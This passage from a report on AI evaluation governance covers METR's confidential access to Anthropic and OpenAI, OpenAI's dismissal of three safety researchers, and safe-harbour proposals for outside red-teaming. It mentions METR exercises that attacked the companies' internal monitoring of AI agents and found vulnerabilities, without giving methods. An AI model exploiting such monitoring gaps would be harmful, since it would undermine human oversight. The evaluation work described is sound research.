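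This objection only partly applies to total transparency, because in the proposal it comes with an agreement that lets both countries slow down. If nobody is racing, a rival gains little by learning how to go faster. A single company that opened its records without such an agreement would face the drawbacks of transparency and get few of the benefits.

Confidentiality can also get evaluators more information. A company that had to publish everything it showed an evaluator would have a reason to show less. Anthropic could decline METR's individual requests, and under such a rule METR would have had no scores from unreleased models to analyse.

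These objections are strong reasons not to publish everything now, but they don't rule out most of Cotra's September proposal. Nobody has to reveal a training method to report a central estimate honestly, say which way each piece of withheld evidence pointed, or let another evaluator read the same files and publish its own judgement. Of these, a second evaluator's judgement would help most with the November assessment, where the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations and METR's own team did not fully agree.

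Other researchers have reason to want more than the companies' own statements. At a September briefing reported in *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan of GovAI said that models inside the labs had not necessarily been through much safety testing. He thought the evaluations that companies publish before a release may not represent how they had been using the model.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

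Evaluators depend on employees speaking frankly to them, and an episode at OpenAI showed how risky doing so can be. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press described both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

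The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policies. Both accounts could be largely true, if the researchers broke a rule about confidential information while doing what they understood to be their work. A company has to be able to enforce some rule of this kind, or it could not give evaluators access at all. But whoever is right, other employees who are unsure what they may say will tell evaluators less, and METR learned much of what it knew about Anthropic from about fifteen conversations. A written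 list of what staff may discuss with an evaluator, agreed before the work begins, would protect both the company and its employees.

OpenAI and METR continued to work together after the dispute. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. The agreement on embedded assessors followed in November.

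### Academics who test models without an invitation

Most academics have no agreement with an AI company, so they test the models everyone can use, under terms of service that often forbid things safety researchers need to do, such as getting around a safeguard. A researcher who does so may lose their account or, in theory, be sued.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies protect outside researchers in two ways. A company offering a legal safe harbour promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow the usual rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour also protects these researchers from having their accounts suspended, which can end a project even without a lawsuit. The company could, for instance, let universities or other independent bodies vet researchers, and give researchers a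 fair way to appeal suspensions. Hundreds of people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

The proposal was based on a practice in computer security, where many companies already promise not to sue people who report flaws responsibly. But an AI company often cannot tell a researcher from a criminal by looking at their requests. Someone who asks a model a hundred times for help with a weapon may be measuring its safeguards or trying to defeat them. Vetting solves part of this problem, but it favours people at well-known institutions.

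Companies have promised AI safety researchers more protection than the law gives them. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a new exemption for AI safety research from the law against breaking digital locks. It found that the obstacles researchers described came mostly from companies' control over their own services, which that law does not govern. In January 2026 HackerOne, a firm that runs programmes for reporting software flaws, published a standard promise that companies can adopt to protect good-faith AI research. Adoption is voluntary, so a researcher still has to check each company's terms.

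Longpre and colleagues returned to the subject in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which also proposed a standard form for reporting flaws. Because the same attack often works on several companies' models, it proposed a centre to pass each report to every affected developer.

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program also give academics free credits to use the companies' models through the ordinary commercial interface. This access is enough to measure bias, test how models respond to particular questions, or compare their answers over time. It does not include the weights, the training data, unreleased models or the internal records that METR examined, and the credits do not by themselves lift the usage rules or the filters on subjects such as hacking.

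The amounts can also be small. OpenAI has offered up to $1,000 per project. AISI's long simulated attack cost $85 per attempt with an older Claude model, so $1,000 would pay for eleven attempts, about enough for one measurement. Longpre and colleagues had already objected that such programmes are underfunded, reach too few kinds of researcher, and let the company choose who studies it. A company that chooses among applicants can favour projects unlikely to embarrass it, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

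### What the terms do to joint work

Confidential access has produced results that nobody could have obtained without it. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. The later exercise at OpenAI also found several. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

Reviewers with private information can also correct a company's reasoning. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR found that the company's staff survey was weak evidence, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the published evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests. It expected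 Anthropic to revise the public version. This is close to what a good peer reviewer does, except that METR had seen material that readers had not.

But the company can also change the project midway. During the autumn assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. The check would have provided evidence on the central assumption in the case for secrecy, that a developer with a lead will use some of that lead to work on safety. Critics of the Fable 5 restrictions had doubted that assumption in June, and they still have no independent figures.

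The partners are also unequal. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. To its credit, METR disclosed both problems itself. But only a few organisations have the expertise for such assessments, and companies want to hire the people who have it.

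University groups would find it hard to join on these terms. A doctoral student needs results to publish, and a coauthor who has not seen the redacted evidence cannot vouch for conclusions that depend on it. Security is another obstacle, as it was in 2019, when OpenAI did not trust university labs to protect GPT-2's weights. METR itself reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. METR had also raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, which few university groups could match.
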